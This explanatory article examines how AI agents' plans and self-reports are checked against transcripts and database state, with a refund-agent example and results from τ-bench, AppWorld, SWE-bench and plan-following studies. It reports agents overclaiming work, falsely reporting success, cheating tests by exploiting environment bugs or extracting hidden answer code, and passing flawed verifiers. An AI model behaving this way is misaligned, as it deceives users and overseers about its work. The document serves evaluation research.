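# Checking AI agents' plans and self-reports against what happens when the plans are carried out

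## What is compared with what when an agent's plan is carried out?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools or acting in an environment. Most agents today are built on a large language model, a program that produces text. Ordinary software around the model, called a harness or scaffold, passes the model's requests to tools such as a search function, a file editor or a payment system, then returns the results so the model can produce the next step. A plan is a set of steps meant to reach a goal. The agent may write one before it starts, as a numbered list or in a sentence or two, and may revise it along the way.

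Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentDecept* that users often see only an agent's report, not the observations, tool calls and changes behind it. Users therefore rely mostly on the agent's own statements. They need to compare those statements with evidence of what happened to find out how far to trust them.

### The refund agent and the evidence it leaves

For example, an online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. A customer with a yearly membership writes that her $40 kettle arrived cracked, she has posted it back, and she wants her money back. The agent has tools for looking up orders, reading and updating the warehouse's returns log, paying refunds and messaging customers. It writes a plan to look up the order, check the returns log to confirm that the kettle has come back, refund $40 to her card and send a confirmation.

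Carrying out the plan produces a transcript, which is the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results in one run. It also changes the state of the environment, such as which entries the refund database holds, how much money is in the customer's account, or where the kettle is. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the two with the example of a flight-booking agent. The transcript may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

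*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. In its notation, a tool call *a* changes the database state *s* to a new state *s′* and returns an observation *o*, written (*s*, *a*) ↦ (*s′*, *o*). The agent receives *o* but never sees *s′* directly. If the payment tool returns "refund issued", the agent has only that message, and anything else it states about the database is inference.

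Tool calls make good evidence because the agent does not write the record of them. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) distinguish between a programming agent's plan and closing report, which the agent writes, and its tool calls, which the scaffold logs as the agent makes them. The agent's messages appear in the same transcript, but that does not make them more credible.

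### Declarations, predictions and accounts

A self-report is any statement an agent makes about its own plan, work or results, though Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich use the term only for the agent's final message. Self-reports come in three kinds, and each needs different evidence.

| Kind of self-report | Example from the refund agent | What a checker compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration: the steps the agent will take | "I will confirm the return, then refund $40 to the card." | The actions in the transcript |
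| Prediction: what the plan will bring about | "The money will arrive by Friday, and the customer will renew her membership." | The later state of the world |
| Account: what the agent did and what resulted | "I confirmed the return, and the customer has her $40." | The transcript and the state |

An agent declares its plan before acting, and the check is whether it then takes the declared steps. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, ask whether the agent completes those steps and whether it does so in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between. They treat the quality of the plan as a separate question, which it has to be. Suppose an agent declares that it will refund a customer's card, finds that the card has expired, and issues store credit instead. It has not followed its declared plan, though the change may have been sensible.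 If it had kept to a bad plan, it would have passed the check, but the customer would still not have the money.

Predictions are harder to check. "The customer will be pleased" specifies no event or date, so almost any later behaviour fits it. Even a precise prediction applies only if the agent carries out the plan. If the agent predicts that a card refund will keep the customer but then issues store credit, her leaving does not refute the prediction, because the agent never gave the card refund. A checker therefore has to use the transcript to confirm that the agent carried out the plan before comparing the prediction with what happened.

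An agent's account of its work usually mixes several claims in one sentence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sort these into actions, non-actions and outcomes. "I confirmed the return" describes an action, and the transcript can show whether the agent opened the returns log. "I did not change her address" describes a non-action, and is supported only if no entry in the whole transcript shows a change to her address. "The customer has her $40" describes an outcome, and the transcript contains at best a tool's message about it.

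An agent's report can be compared with its transcript or with the state of the environment. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, study overclaiming, where an agent reports work that its transcript shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studies false success, where an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the environment contradicts it. For example, the agent might tell a customer that a refund has been issued when the database has no record of it. Either failure can occur without the other. If an agent claims to have checked the returns log but never opened it, and happens to pay the right refund, it has overclaimed about a successful task. An agent can also report a false success without inventing any work, for example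 by describing all its tool calls correctly but adding that the customer has her money when the bank has rejected the transfer.

### Truthful and honest statements

An account can be false without being a lie. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a statement truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time. When the referee repeats one of their mistakes, the statement is honest but not truthful.

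A checker who looked only at the database could fail the refund agent for an honest mistake and pass it when it lied. In the first case, the payment tool returns "refund issued" and the agent tells the customer that she has been refunded, but the payment provider has rejected the transfer without passing the error on. The agent's statement is false, but it had reason to believe it. In the second case, the tool returns an error and the agent's own notes treat the refund as failed, yet it tells the customer that the refund went through. Unknown to the agent, the provider had completed the payment just before the connection broke. The agent lied, even though its statement happened to be true.

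Philosophers have long recognized that a lie can happen to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) uses an example from Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", in which a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the man is elsewhere, but the man is in the cemetery. The traditional definition of lying requires both that the speaker believe the statement is false and that he intend his hearers to believe it, so the prisoner lied. The encyclopedia calls a statement "truthful" when the speaker believes it, while Friedl and colleagues would call such a statement honest.

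We should therefore distinguish what a model says, what it believes and what is true. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, measures honesty by comparing the model's statements with its beliefs, and accuracy by comparing its beliefs with the facts. *Truthful AI* (2021) observes that it is extremely difficult to make many statements without ever being wrong, but that it may be possible to build a fully honest AI system.

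For a program, "belief" needs a definition that does not lean on an inner life. Friedl and colleagues represent an agent's beliefs as a model that assigns probabilities to facts. An answer *y* to a question about some fact *Y* is honest when, given what the agent has observed, its model assigns no other answer a higher probability:

Pr(*Y* = *y* | observations) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *ŷ* | observations), for every possible answer *ŷ*.

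Under this definition, an agent is honest if it gives its best guess. An agent whose model assigns a 55 percent probability to the refund having gone through can say without qualification that it did, and still count as honest. Many customers would feel misled. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that asking how confident the agent is would require a different definition.

Applying any such definition requires finding out what the agent believed, which a transcript can only partly show. Zhang and colleagues treat the result of code that an agent runs in one turn as unknown to the agent until the next turn. A payment error that arrives after the agent has messaged the customer therefore does not make the message a lie. This rule establishes what information the agent had received, but not whether the model took it in or how it interpreted it. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI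 Safety Research Priorities* (2025), researchers can in some cases determine from a model's internals what it assesses to be true, and where they cannot, honesty has no operational definition. Smyth and colleagues ask only whether the agent did the work it reported, which requires no inference about intent.

The same distinction applies to statements about the future. A declaration is honest if the agent was on course to act as declared at the time. A later change of plan for good reason does not make it dishonest. A prediction is honest if it gives the agent's best estimate, even if it turns out to be wrong.

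### Four kinds of result

Even when an agent is perfectly honest, how much a checker can learn from a run depends on the result being checked. The refund plan has at least four results worth checking, and they differ in how a checker could learn about them.

As soon as the agent has acted, a program can query the database to see whether a $40 refund was recorded against the right order. Anthropic sketches a grading scheme for a similar refund case, in which one check tests whether the refund's status is "processed" and the support ticket's status is "resolved".

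Whether the customer renews her membership is a delayed result. If her membership runs for another eleven months, the shop's records won't show the answer until then. Much else will have happened to her in the meantime, including price rises, so the reason for her decision will be unclear.

Whether the kettle came back may be a hidden result, a fact that is missing from the available observations or recorded wrongly in them. Suppose someone falsified the returns log by entering "kettle received" when no kettle had arrived. The refund in the database matches the log, so a manager who reads both finds nothing wrong. Anyone could still check the shelf to find out whether the kettle came back.

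Whether a fact is hidden depends on who is looking. If the agent wrote the false line in the log, its transcript contains the tool call that wrote it, so a manager who has the transcript as well as the log can discover this. If a warehouse worker wrote the line, the transcript contains no such call, and the agent may have been deceived along with the manager. Friedl and colleagues call a fact latent for a party that does not observe it directly. Such a fact can still leave traces, and better instruments can make it observable. Their example is the planet Neptune, whose position astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846.

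A result is unmeasurable when there is no agreed measure for it, as with whether the customer was treated fairly. One manager might say she was, because the agent followed the refund policy to the letter. Another might object that regular customers get their postage back as well, or that the agent made her explain the crack three times. Both could have the full transcript, the database and a camera in the warehouse and still disagree, because they have no agreed measure of fairness to apply. In Anthropic's grading scheme for the refund case, a language model scores whether the agent showed empathy, but producing a score doesn't make it an agreed measure. The same guide in effect acknowledges this problem for research work, where it notes that experts may disagree on whether a synthesis is comprehensive.

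The label applies to a result rather than to a plan, and it can change. Whether the customer renews becomes observable when the year is up, but it may stay hidden permanently if the customer dies or the shop loses its records. A shop could also define "fair" as "refunded within three days", which it can measure. It would then know how quickly it pays refunds, but its managers could still disagree about whether they are fair.

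### What the run adds to the plan

A reviewer can learn a good deal from an agent's plan just by reading it. For example, the reviewer can spot a refund above the shop's limit or a missing identity check before any money moves.

A written plan cannot show what the agent will actually do or what will happen when it acts. The agent may skip the step it promised. Each tool call also tests an assumption in the plan. The order lookup, for example, may show that a colleague refunded the same kettle last week, which neither the agent nor the reviewer could have known from the plan because nobody had yet queried the database.

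A checker who wants to know how an agent carried out a task has to examine the steps, not just the final result. Oota and colleagues point out that final success does not show whether an agent followed a deliberate plan or reached the goal by an inefficient route, by memorization or by chance. An agent can also break a rule and still produce the correct result. Yao and colleagues give the case of an agent that enters the correct return in the database without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, as the shop's policy requires.

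Carrying out a plan also shows only what followed from that plan on that occasion, so no amount of records can show what another plan would have produced. Suppose the agent refunds the $40 and the customer renews. The refund may have kept her, or she might have renewed even if the agent had sent a replacement kettle or refused outright, because she likes the shop's teapots. The transcript and the database would be the same in all these cases.

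Carrying out a plan shows only what happened under that plan, so we can directly check only some of an agent's statements against the result. "The refund went through" is about what happened. "The refund kept the customer" also depends on whether the customer would have left without the refund, and "this was the best option" depends on how the other options would have turned out, even if the agent reports it as a plain fact. A single result is also weak evidence of a plan's quality, because a good plan can fail through bad luck and a poor one can succeed.

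In an artificial environment, a tester can partly observe what would have happened under a different plan. The databases in *τ-bench* can start from the same contents every time, so a tester could run the refund plan, restore the database and try a replacement kettle instead. The simulated customer's and the agent's wording will vary between runs, so the tester would need several runs of each plan to tell a real difference from that variation. With real customers, the shop can compare groups that received different treatment to learn how a refund affects renewals on average, but nobody can observe what this particular customer would have done without her $40.

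## How is a plan checked when its result can be seen at once?

A program can check the refund entry at once. Researchers call this a state-based check because the verdict depends on the state the agent leaves behind.

To check the cracked-kettle refund this way, a tester loads a database that contains the order, a returns log entry showing the kettle was received, and no refund for the order. The tester also writes down that success means one new $40 refund against the right order and card, with every other record unchanged. The agent then handles the request without seeing this condition. When it stops, a program checks the final database against the condition and passes or fails the run.

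### Building a check

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a successor to τ-bench, adds tasks in which an agent helps a simulated customer whose phone isn't working. The researchers build each task from short functions. One creates a fault, for example by switching on airplane mode, another repairs it, and another defines what must be true at the end, such as that the phone has service. Before any agent attempts the task, a program applies the fault and then the repair to confirm that the end condition holds. It also confirms that the condition fails until every step of the repair is in place, so an agent can't pass by completing only part of the repair. The researchers generated 2,285 tasks by combining these functions and kept 114.

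In the shop and airline tasks, the program compares the agent's final database with a target database. AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark, instead uses assertions, which are statements about the final database that must all be true. According to *ProST* (2025), AppWorld simulates nine everyday applications, including Gmail and the payment service Venmo, and has 750 tasks with hand-written assertions. One task asks the agent to send Venmo payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The assertions check which tables changed, whether the older requests are intact, and whether each new request has the right amount for its recipient.

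A list of assertions can miss changes that its writer didn't think of. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, distinguishes a task's postcondition, the changes it requires, from its frame condition, the requirement that everything else stay the same. Abrich planted errors in correct AppWorld runs. The assertions rejected all 168 runs with missing work or a wrong value. But when Abrich repeated the last action of a correct run, 6 of 48 runs passed even though the repeat left an unwanted extra record, such as a second payment request to the same coworker. No assertion counted the new payment requests.

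Abrich designed these edits after reading the assertions' source code, so the counts show that the assertions have gaps, but not how often agents make errors that the assertions miss. Agents did make the same payment-request call twice in 29 of the 249 published AppWorld runs that created a payment request, but all 29 runs failed, so none was wrongly passed.

Comparing the whole database would catch the extra payment request, but it can also reject correct work, because timestamps differ from run to run and some tasks have several acceptable end states. For example, if the customer would have been equally happy with store credit, a target database that contains only a card refund is too strict.

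The tester also has to restore the same starting state before every run, and copying the database back may not be enough. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes two AppWorld end states that matched in a database comparison but gave different results for the same further call. This happened because the comparison had left out the state of the random-number generator, and the difference disappeared once the researchers aligned the generators.

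Software tests apply the same method to code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes SWE-bench, which takes its problems from issues that developers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The starting state is the project's code just before the fix. The agent reads the issue's description and changes the code, then a program runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The rest pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which enforces part of the frame condition. The agent succeeds only if every test passes.

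### Setting the condition before the run

A tester who decides what counts as success after seeing the result can justify almost any verdict. Suppose the customer asks for a card refund and the agent gives her store credit. A manager who wants to keep the agent might accept the credit as good enough, while one who wants to drop it might call the run a failure, and we would learn little about the agent from either verdict. If the tester has written "card refund" into the success condition beforehand, the agent has a real chance of failing, so a pass is informative.

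Conditions fixed in advance can still be wrong. The fair response is to correct the condition and regrade every agent against it, since excusing a single run would bring back the original problem. Sierra, which develops τ-bench, reports in *τ³-Bench* that it corrected some wrong expected actions in its older tasks after outside audits.

The condition should also not depend on what the agent says. A checker that looked for "your refund has been processed" in the closing message would pass any agent that wrote it. Advani found such claims in many failed runs on both τ²-bench and AppWorld, and could identify them only because neither benchmark scores runs by the agent's own account. In AppWorld, the agent can record its status as "success" or "fail", but separate tests of the database determine whether it succeeded.

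### Succeeding every time

One successful run shows that an agent can do a task, but a shop needs to know how often it will succeed. τ-bench therefore reports pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* runs of the same task. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, that chance is *pᵏ*. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time has a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, of succeeding in all of eight runs. The same agent is almost certain to succeed at least once in those eight runs, so showing only its best attempt provides almost no evidence of reliability.

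The formula applies to one task at a time. Applying it to an average over many tasks usually makes the agent look less consistent than it is, because tasks differ in difficulty. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5 four times on each of τ-bench's shop tasks. It succeeded in 79 percent of runs. The formula gives about a 39 percent chance of succeeding all four times (0.79⁴), but GPT-5 did so on 58 percent of tasks. In the extreme case, an agent that always solves 79 percent of tasks and never solves the rest would still score 79 percent however many times the tester repeated them.

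If the agent fails only when a card has expired, the shop can send those refunds to a person, but if it fails at random, every refund carries some risk.

### When the checker is wrong

So far we have treated a pass as a real success, but a checker can pass a failed run or fail a successful one. Suppose it passes a share *s* of real successes and a share *f* of real failures, and the agent really succeeds on a share *p* of tasks. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a pass is a real success is

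Pr(success | pass) = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Take a checker that passes 98 percent of real successes and 10 percent of real failures. Over 1,000 runs, it would give these results for a strong agent and a weak one:

| | Agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks | Agent that succeeds on 20% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes that pass | 784 | 196 |
| Real failures that pass | 20 | 80 |
| Share of passes that are real successes | 97.5% | 71.0% |
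| Real successes that fail | 16 | 4 |
| Real failures that fail | 180 | 720 |
| Share of fails that are real successes | 8.2% | 0.6% |

A pass is less reliable when it comes from the weak agent, because that agent fails four times as often and the checker passes some failures by mistake. The weak agent's measured success rate is also too high, at 27.6 percent when the true rate is 20 percent. The strong agent's measured rate is 80.4 percent, which is close to its true rate.

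A tester who knows *s* and *f* can correct the measured rate *m* by calculating (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). For the weak agent, this is (0.276 − 0.10) / 0.88, or 0.20. The correction assumes that the checker's error rates are the same for every agent, which is doubtful because an agent that has learned to exploit a checker's gaps will get more of its failures passed. Abrich points out that three published training methods calculate their rewards from AppWorld's test verdicts alone, so a run with a duplicate payment request can earn as much as a correct one.

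Repeating the runs doesn't remove this kind of error either, because any gap in the tests for a template is there every time. AppWorld and WorkArena, a benchmark of office software tasks that Abrich also audited, build several variants of a task from one template. In 107 of 109 groups of such variants, the tests gave the same verdict on every run with the same planted error.

For strong agents, the bigger problem is that the checker marks some successful runs as failures. With the same checker, about 8 percent of the strong agent's recorded failures are really successes, compared with about 30 percent for an agent that succeeds on 95 percent of tasks. As agents improve, checker errors therefore make up a larger share of their recorded failures.

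### What audits of checkers have found

OpenAI ran into this problem with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems it selected from SWE-bench in 2024 after three experts reviewed each candidate. The best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tests. It took the 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified any fault they reported.

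OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that 59.4 percent of the 138 problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the description covers one bug but the tests cover three.

OpenAI audited problems that a model had struggled with, and faulty tests are one reason a model struggles, so the 59.4 percent doesn't represent the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are about 16 percent of the full 500, and the audit did not look for faults in the other 362. Some passes were also suspect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one case, the model's reasoning showed that it remembered a parameter name from the project's later release notes, so it passed partly from memory.

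OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Researchers working with AI agents then reviewed the flagged tasks and judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4 percent of all the public tasks. Software engineers, five to a task, also reviewed the flagged tasks and judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. Nobody reviewed the unflagged tasks further, so both counts could be too low.

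Some of these faults let bad work pass. The engineers chose inadequate test coverage as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the other review. The best model had passed 80.3 percent of the tasks, or about 587, but even by the lower count of faults only 531 tasks were sound, so at least 50 or so of the passes must have come from tasks that OpenAI considered broken.

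*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of every task and puts the unsolvable share at 15 to 24 percent. This may differ from OpenAI's figure partly because it covers only tasks that are ambiguous or too strict, while OpenAI also counted tasks that are too easy to pass.

Database checks have similar faults. *SABER* (2025) found contradictory booking policies in τ-bench's airline tasks. It also found shop tasks with instructions for the agent to use "the credit card" when the customer had several. *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a page of Princeton University's agent leaderboard, keeps only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks. Some of the removed tasks had answer keys with the wrong passenger details or required a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids.

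The simulated customer can also make mistakes, so an agent may fail because the customer gave it the wrong instructions. Barres and colleagues found customer errors in 40 percent of τ-bench's shop conversations, and critical errors in 12 percent. In their own phone tasks, where the customer has a fixed set of tools, the figures were 16 and 6 percent.

### Should the route count as well as the result?

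Even with a perfect record of the final state, evaluators still have to decide what counts as success. METR, which tests the capabilities of AI models, faced this problem in June 2026 while measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

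METR (2026) found that the model often cheated, either by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods that the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting the same attempts as successes raised the estimate to over 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval was 13 to 11,400 hours.

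METR considers none of these figures robust. Each way of scoring cheating has a drawback. Counting it as failure may underestimate the model's ability, since a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Any rule that treats cheating differently from honest success also depends on detecting it, which usually means looking at the steps the model took.

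There are still good reasons to grade only outcomes. A customer who is owed $40 cares mainly about getting it, and an agent may find a good route that the tester never considered. Outcome checks also take few resources to run and give the same verdict each time, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives as a reason to use τ-bench for tests with repeated runs.

Grading the procedure often requires an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's work, and judges make mistakes. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) compared a judge with a programmed check on 488 airline transcripts, most from agents the researchers had deliberately impaired. The two agreed on 75 percent of verdicts. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.21. Either grader could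 have been wrong in a given case, but a tester would get noticeably different results depending on which one they used.

The reason to grade an agent's procedure as well is that an outcome can be right for bad reasons. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from a project's history of changes. The copied fixes passed the tests but gave little evidence that the models could fix a bug nobody had fixed before. Similarly, a refund agent that skips the returns log may be right to refund this kettle, but it will also refund a customer who never returned hers.

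Cao and colleagues tried to measure how common such cases are. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, published in March 2026, starts with runs that τ-bench counts as successes and checks six further conditions. The agent must follow the shop's or airline's policy and describe it accurately, report data correctly, and do what it claims to have done. It must also respect the customer's stated wishes and answer her questions. They call a run that breaks any of these conditions a "corrupt success".

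GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 attempted the shop and airline tasks. Between 27 and 78 percent of the reported successes broke at least one condition, with GPT-5 at the low end and Mistral at the high end. Under the stricter standard, GPT-5's success rate on the shop tasks fell from 79 to 58 percent, Kimi's from 61 to 27 percent, and Mistral's from 68 to 16 percent, which put Mistral behind Kimi. No model met the stricter standard in all four runs on more than 24 percent of tasks.

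These figures depend heavily on the conditions a run must meet. Misquoting a policy counts as much as making a forbidden payment, and adding conditions can only increase the number of corrupt successes. GPT-5 also judged the runs, including its own. Cao and colleagues reviewed by hand all 131 corrupt successes it reported on the airline tasks and confirmed about 94 to 95 percent of them. Because they reviewed only those cases, they couldn't tell how many violations the judge had missed.

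Many of the violations were also more than procedural. Misstatements of policy made up 26 to 48 percent of the violations in the airline cases, depending on the model. If an agent issues the correct refund but tells the customer that she can never return anything again, she leaves with a false belief. That is a bad outcome for her, and it counts as procedural only because the check covers only the database.

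A shop can therefore get much of the benefit of grading procedure without grading every step. If its policy requires the agent to open the returns log before paying, a program can check the tool calls to see whether it did, and the agent can do the other steps in any order. The shop would need an LLM judge only for rules that a program can't test, such as a requirement to describe the refund policy accurately. A person could then review a sample of the judge's verdicts, including some of the runs it passed.

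## Do agents do what they say they will do, and foresee what follows?

A program that checks whether the refund agent opened the returns log tests one step that the shop chose. An agent's declaration usually contains several steps, so a verifier has to find each one among the tool calls and check that they occur in the declared order.

### Matching declared steps to actions

Suppose the refund agent declares that it will look up the order, check the returns log, refund the card and message the customer. Its transcript shows two order lookups, a card refund, a check of the returns log and a message. All four declared steps appear and the extra lookup is harmless, but the agent departed from its plan by checking the log after refunding the card, too late to prevent a wrong refund.

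Oota and colleagues built a verifier along these lines. It drops any text in the plan that doesn't describe an action, then uses rules written for each benchmark to try to match each remaining step to an action in the transcript with the same purpose and target. The matched actions must occur in the same order as the steps, and a single unmatched step fails the run. In one household task, the agent planned to fetch a mug from the countertop, wash it and put it in the coffee machine. The agent visited two countertops before it took the mug, but the verifier did not count the extra stop against it.

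Matching free-form plans to actions involves judgment. If a plan begins with "look around and identify the location of a pillow", a reader has to decide whether walking to the sofa and then the armchair counts. Two people who independently read 100 ALFWorld runs agreed on 71 percent of them, with a kappa of 0.35. The verifier agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34. Its percentages are rough because agreement was low in every case.

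### How often agents keep to their own plans

Oota and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, none of which is among the strongest models of 2026. The models attempted 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home, and the 500 coding problems of SWE-bench Verified. They also attempted 1,341 website tasks from Mind2Web and 204 from WebArena.

In the main test, the model wrote a plan and then worked in an ordinary loop, reasoning about the latest result and choosing the next action. The plan stayed in the model's context, but the model did not have to follow it. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent carried out its declared steps in order.

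| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

Oota and colleagues give a range of 22 to 45 percent across three benchmarks in their abstract. That range excludes WebArena, where agents did better, and, without explanation, Gemma's 12.1 percent on SWE-bench. The full range is about 12 to 68 percent. The WebArena results are the least certain, because elsewhere in the paper they give 65.6 to 69.1 percent for the same benchmark.

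Agents were less likely to follow longer plans. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek followed 39 percent of its plans of four or five steps, 31 percent of those with six or seven, and 10 percent of those with eight to ten. Much of this decline would occur even if the agent were equally reliable at every step. An agent that carries out each step with probability 0.8 will complete a five-step plan 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵) and a ten-step plan 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰).

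In ALFWorld, Gemma followed 50 percent of its plans with four or five steps, but only 5 percent of those with six or seven. Longer plans have more steps at which an agent can deviate, but that does not fully explain the drop. If Gemma had been equally likely to follow each step, we would expect it to have followed roughly 30 percent or more of the longer plans. Longer plans may belong to harder tasks. Agents also had at most 24 actions per task, so a long plan left them fewer actions for searching.

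### What happens when software enforces the plan

Oota and colleagues also tried taking the decision to follow the plan away from the model. The model chose one of four ways of organizing its work, and a program then ran the task in that way:

- A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps that the agent may not change.
- A sequential plan lets the agent revise the remaining steps after each result.
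- A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals, which a coordinating model hands out to workers.
- A search plan consists of several rival plans. The agent carries out each from a fresh start, and an LLM judge picks the best run.

The largest improvement was on ALFWorld, where DeepSeek's success rate rose from 48 percent with an unenforced plan to 92 percent with search. Search had the advantage of running more than three plans per task on average. But when DeepSeek made three ordinary runs without a plan and the same judge picked the best, it succeeded on only 53 percent of tasks. At least one of the three runs succeeded on 60 percent of tasks, so even a perfect judge could not have matched the result with search.

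The predefined plan, which holds the agent to its list most strictly, raised DeepSeek's success rate only from 48 to 56 percent and Qwen's from 54 to 55 percent. DeepSeek reached 84 percent with hierarchical plans. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from dividing up the task or trying several approaches, and little of it from following a fixed list. These results don't support the conclusion that agents fail because they don't stick to their plans.

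The 92 percent also depends on the researchers applying search to every task. When DeepSeek chose the type of plan itself, it succeeded on 72 percent.

On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek solved 38 percent of tasks with no plan, 36 percent with an unenforced plan, and 44 percent with hierarchical plans. The unenforced plan may have slightly hurt its performance.

Software can make an agent follow a plan's steps in order, but that doesn't guarantee the agent will finish the plan. With predefined plans, DeepSeek completed every step on 59 percent of ALFWorld tasks, 9 percent of Mind2Web tasks and 1 percent of SWE-bench tasks before it reached its limits. If a plan's last step is to issue a refund, the customer won't get it if the agent runs out of actions first, even if it carried out every earlier step perfectly.

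### When people write the plan

Developers often give an agent its plan instead of asking it to write one. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a scaffold for programming agents, with four models. SWE-agent's standard instructions tell the agent to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code and validate the patch. The agent did not declare this plan itself, so if it skips a step, it is failing to follow an instruction rather than failing to do what it said it would do. The study still shows how strongly a written plan influences what an agent does.

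Liu and colleagues measure compliance in three parts. Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run. Order is the length of the longest correctly ordered series of phases divided by the number of phases in the plan. Each phase's position is set by its first appearance. Fidelity falls when the agent adds kinds of work that the plan doesn't mention. The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops covers two of the plan's four phases, so it scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, or 0.63 overall.

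These phases are much easier to recognize than the steps of a free-form plan. Two annotators and the automatic labels agreed almost perfectly on 320 sampled actions, with a kappa of 0.99. But the measure is coarse, because an agent that writes a useless test gets the same credit for validation as one that writes a good test.

The models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small, a coding model, followed the phases in order but added work that wasn't in the plan. DeepSeek-V3 added almost no extra work, but it often left out phases or changed their order. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, and its approach seemed to vary with the difficulty of the problem.

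Agents followed the plan more closely on problems they solved than on problems they failed. This alone is weak evidence that compliance helps, since easy problems may be easier both to solve and to approach in the standard order, so Liu and colleagues also changed the instructions. Removing the plan lowered the success rate, and so did removing a single phase, even one the agent usually ignored. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and raised the success rate.

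Agents did worse with a bad plan than with no plan. Adding a sensible step, such as running the project's existing tests before starting, could also hurt performance if the step did not fit the way the model normally worked. A shop that writes a detailed procedure for its refund agent should therefore test whether the procedure improves the agent's work, even if each step looks reasonable.

### When a change of plan misleads the user

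If the refund agent finds that a card has expired, it has a reason to change its plan that it didn't have when it wrote the plan. The change is harder to justify if the agent skips the returns log and nothing in the transcript explains why. A tester can tell these cases apart by running the same task with and without an obstacle. If the agent departs from its plan only when the obstacle is present, it is probably adapting to the obstacle.

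Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, tested how models respond when a tool fails. In 300 tasks, they replaced the result of an important tool with an error, made a suitable substitute available, and asked the model for its next action. Gemini 3 Pro chose the substitute in 78 percent of cases and GPT-5 in 76 percent. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, chose it in 42 percent, and in another 46 percent it used a different tool to do something else. Gemini 2.5 Flash retried the broken tool in 24 percent of cases. Sun and colleagues treat the substitute as the best choice, though one retry would also be reasonable in some cases, such as when a payment service has briefly gone offline.

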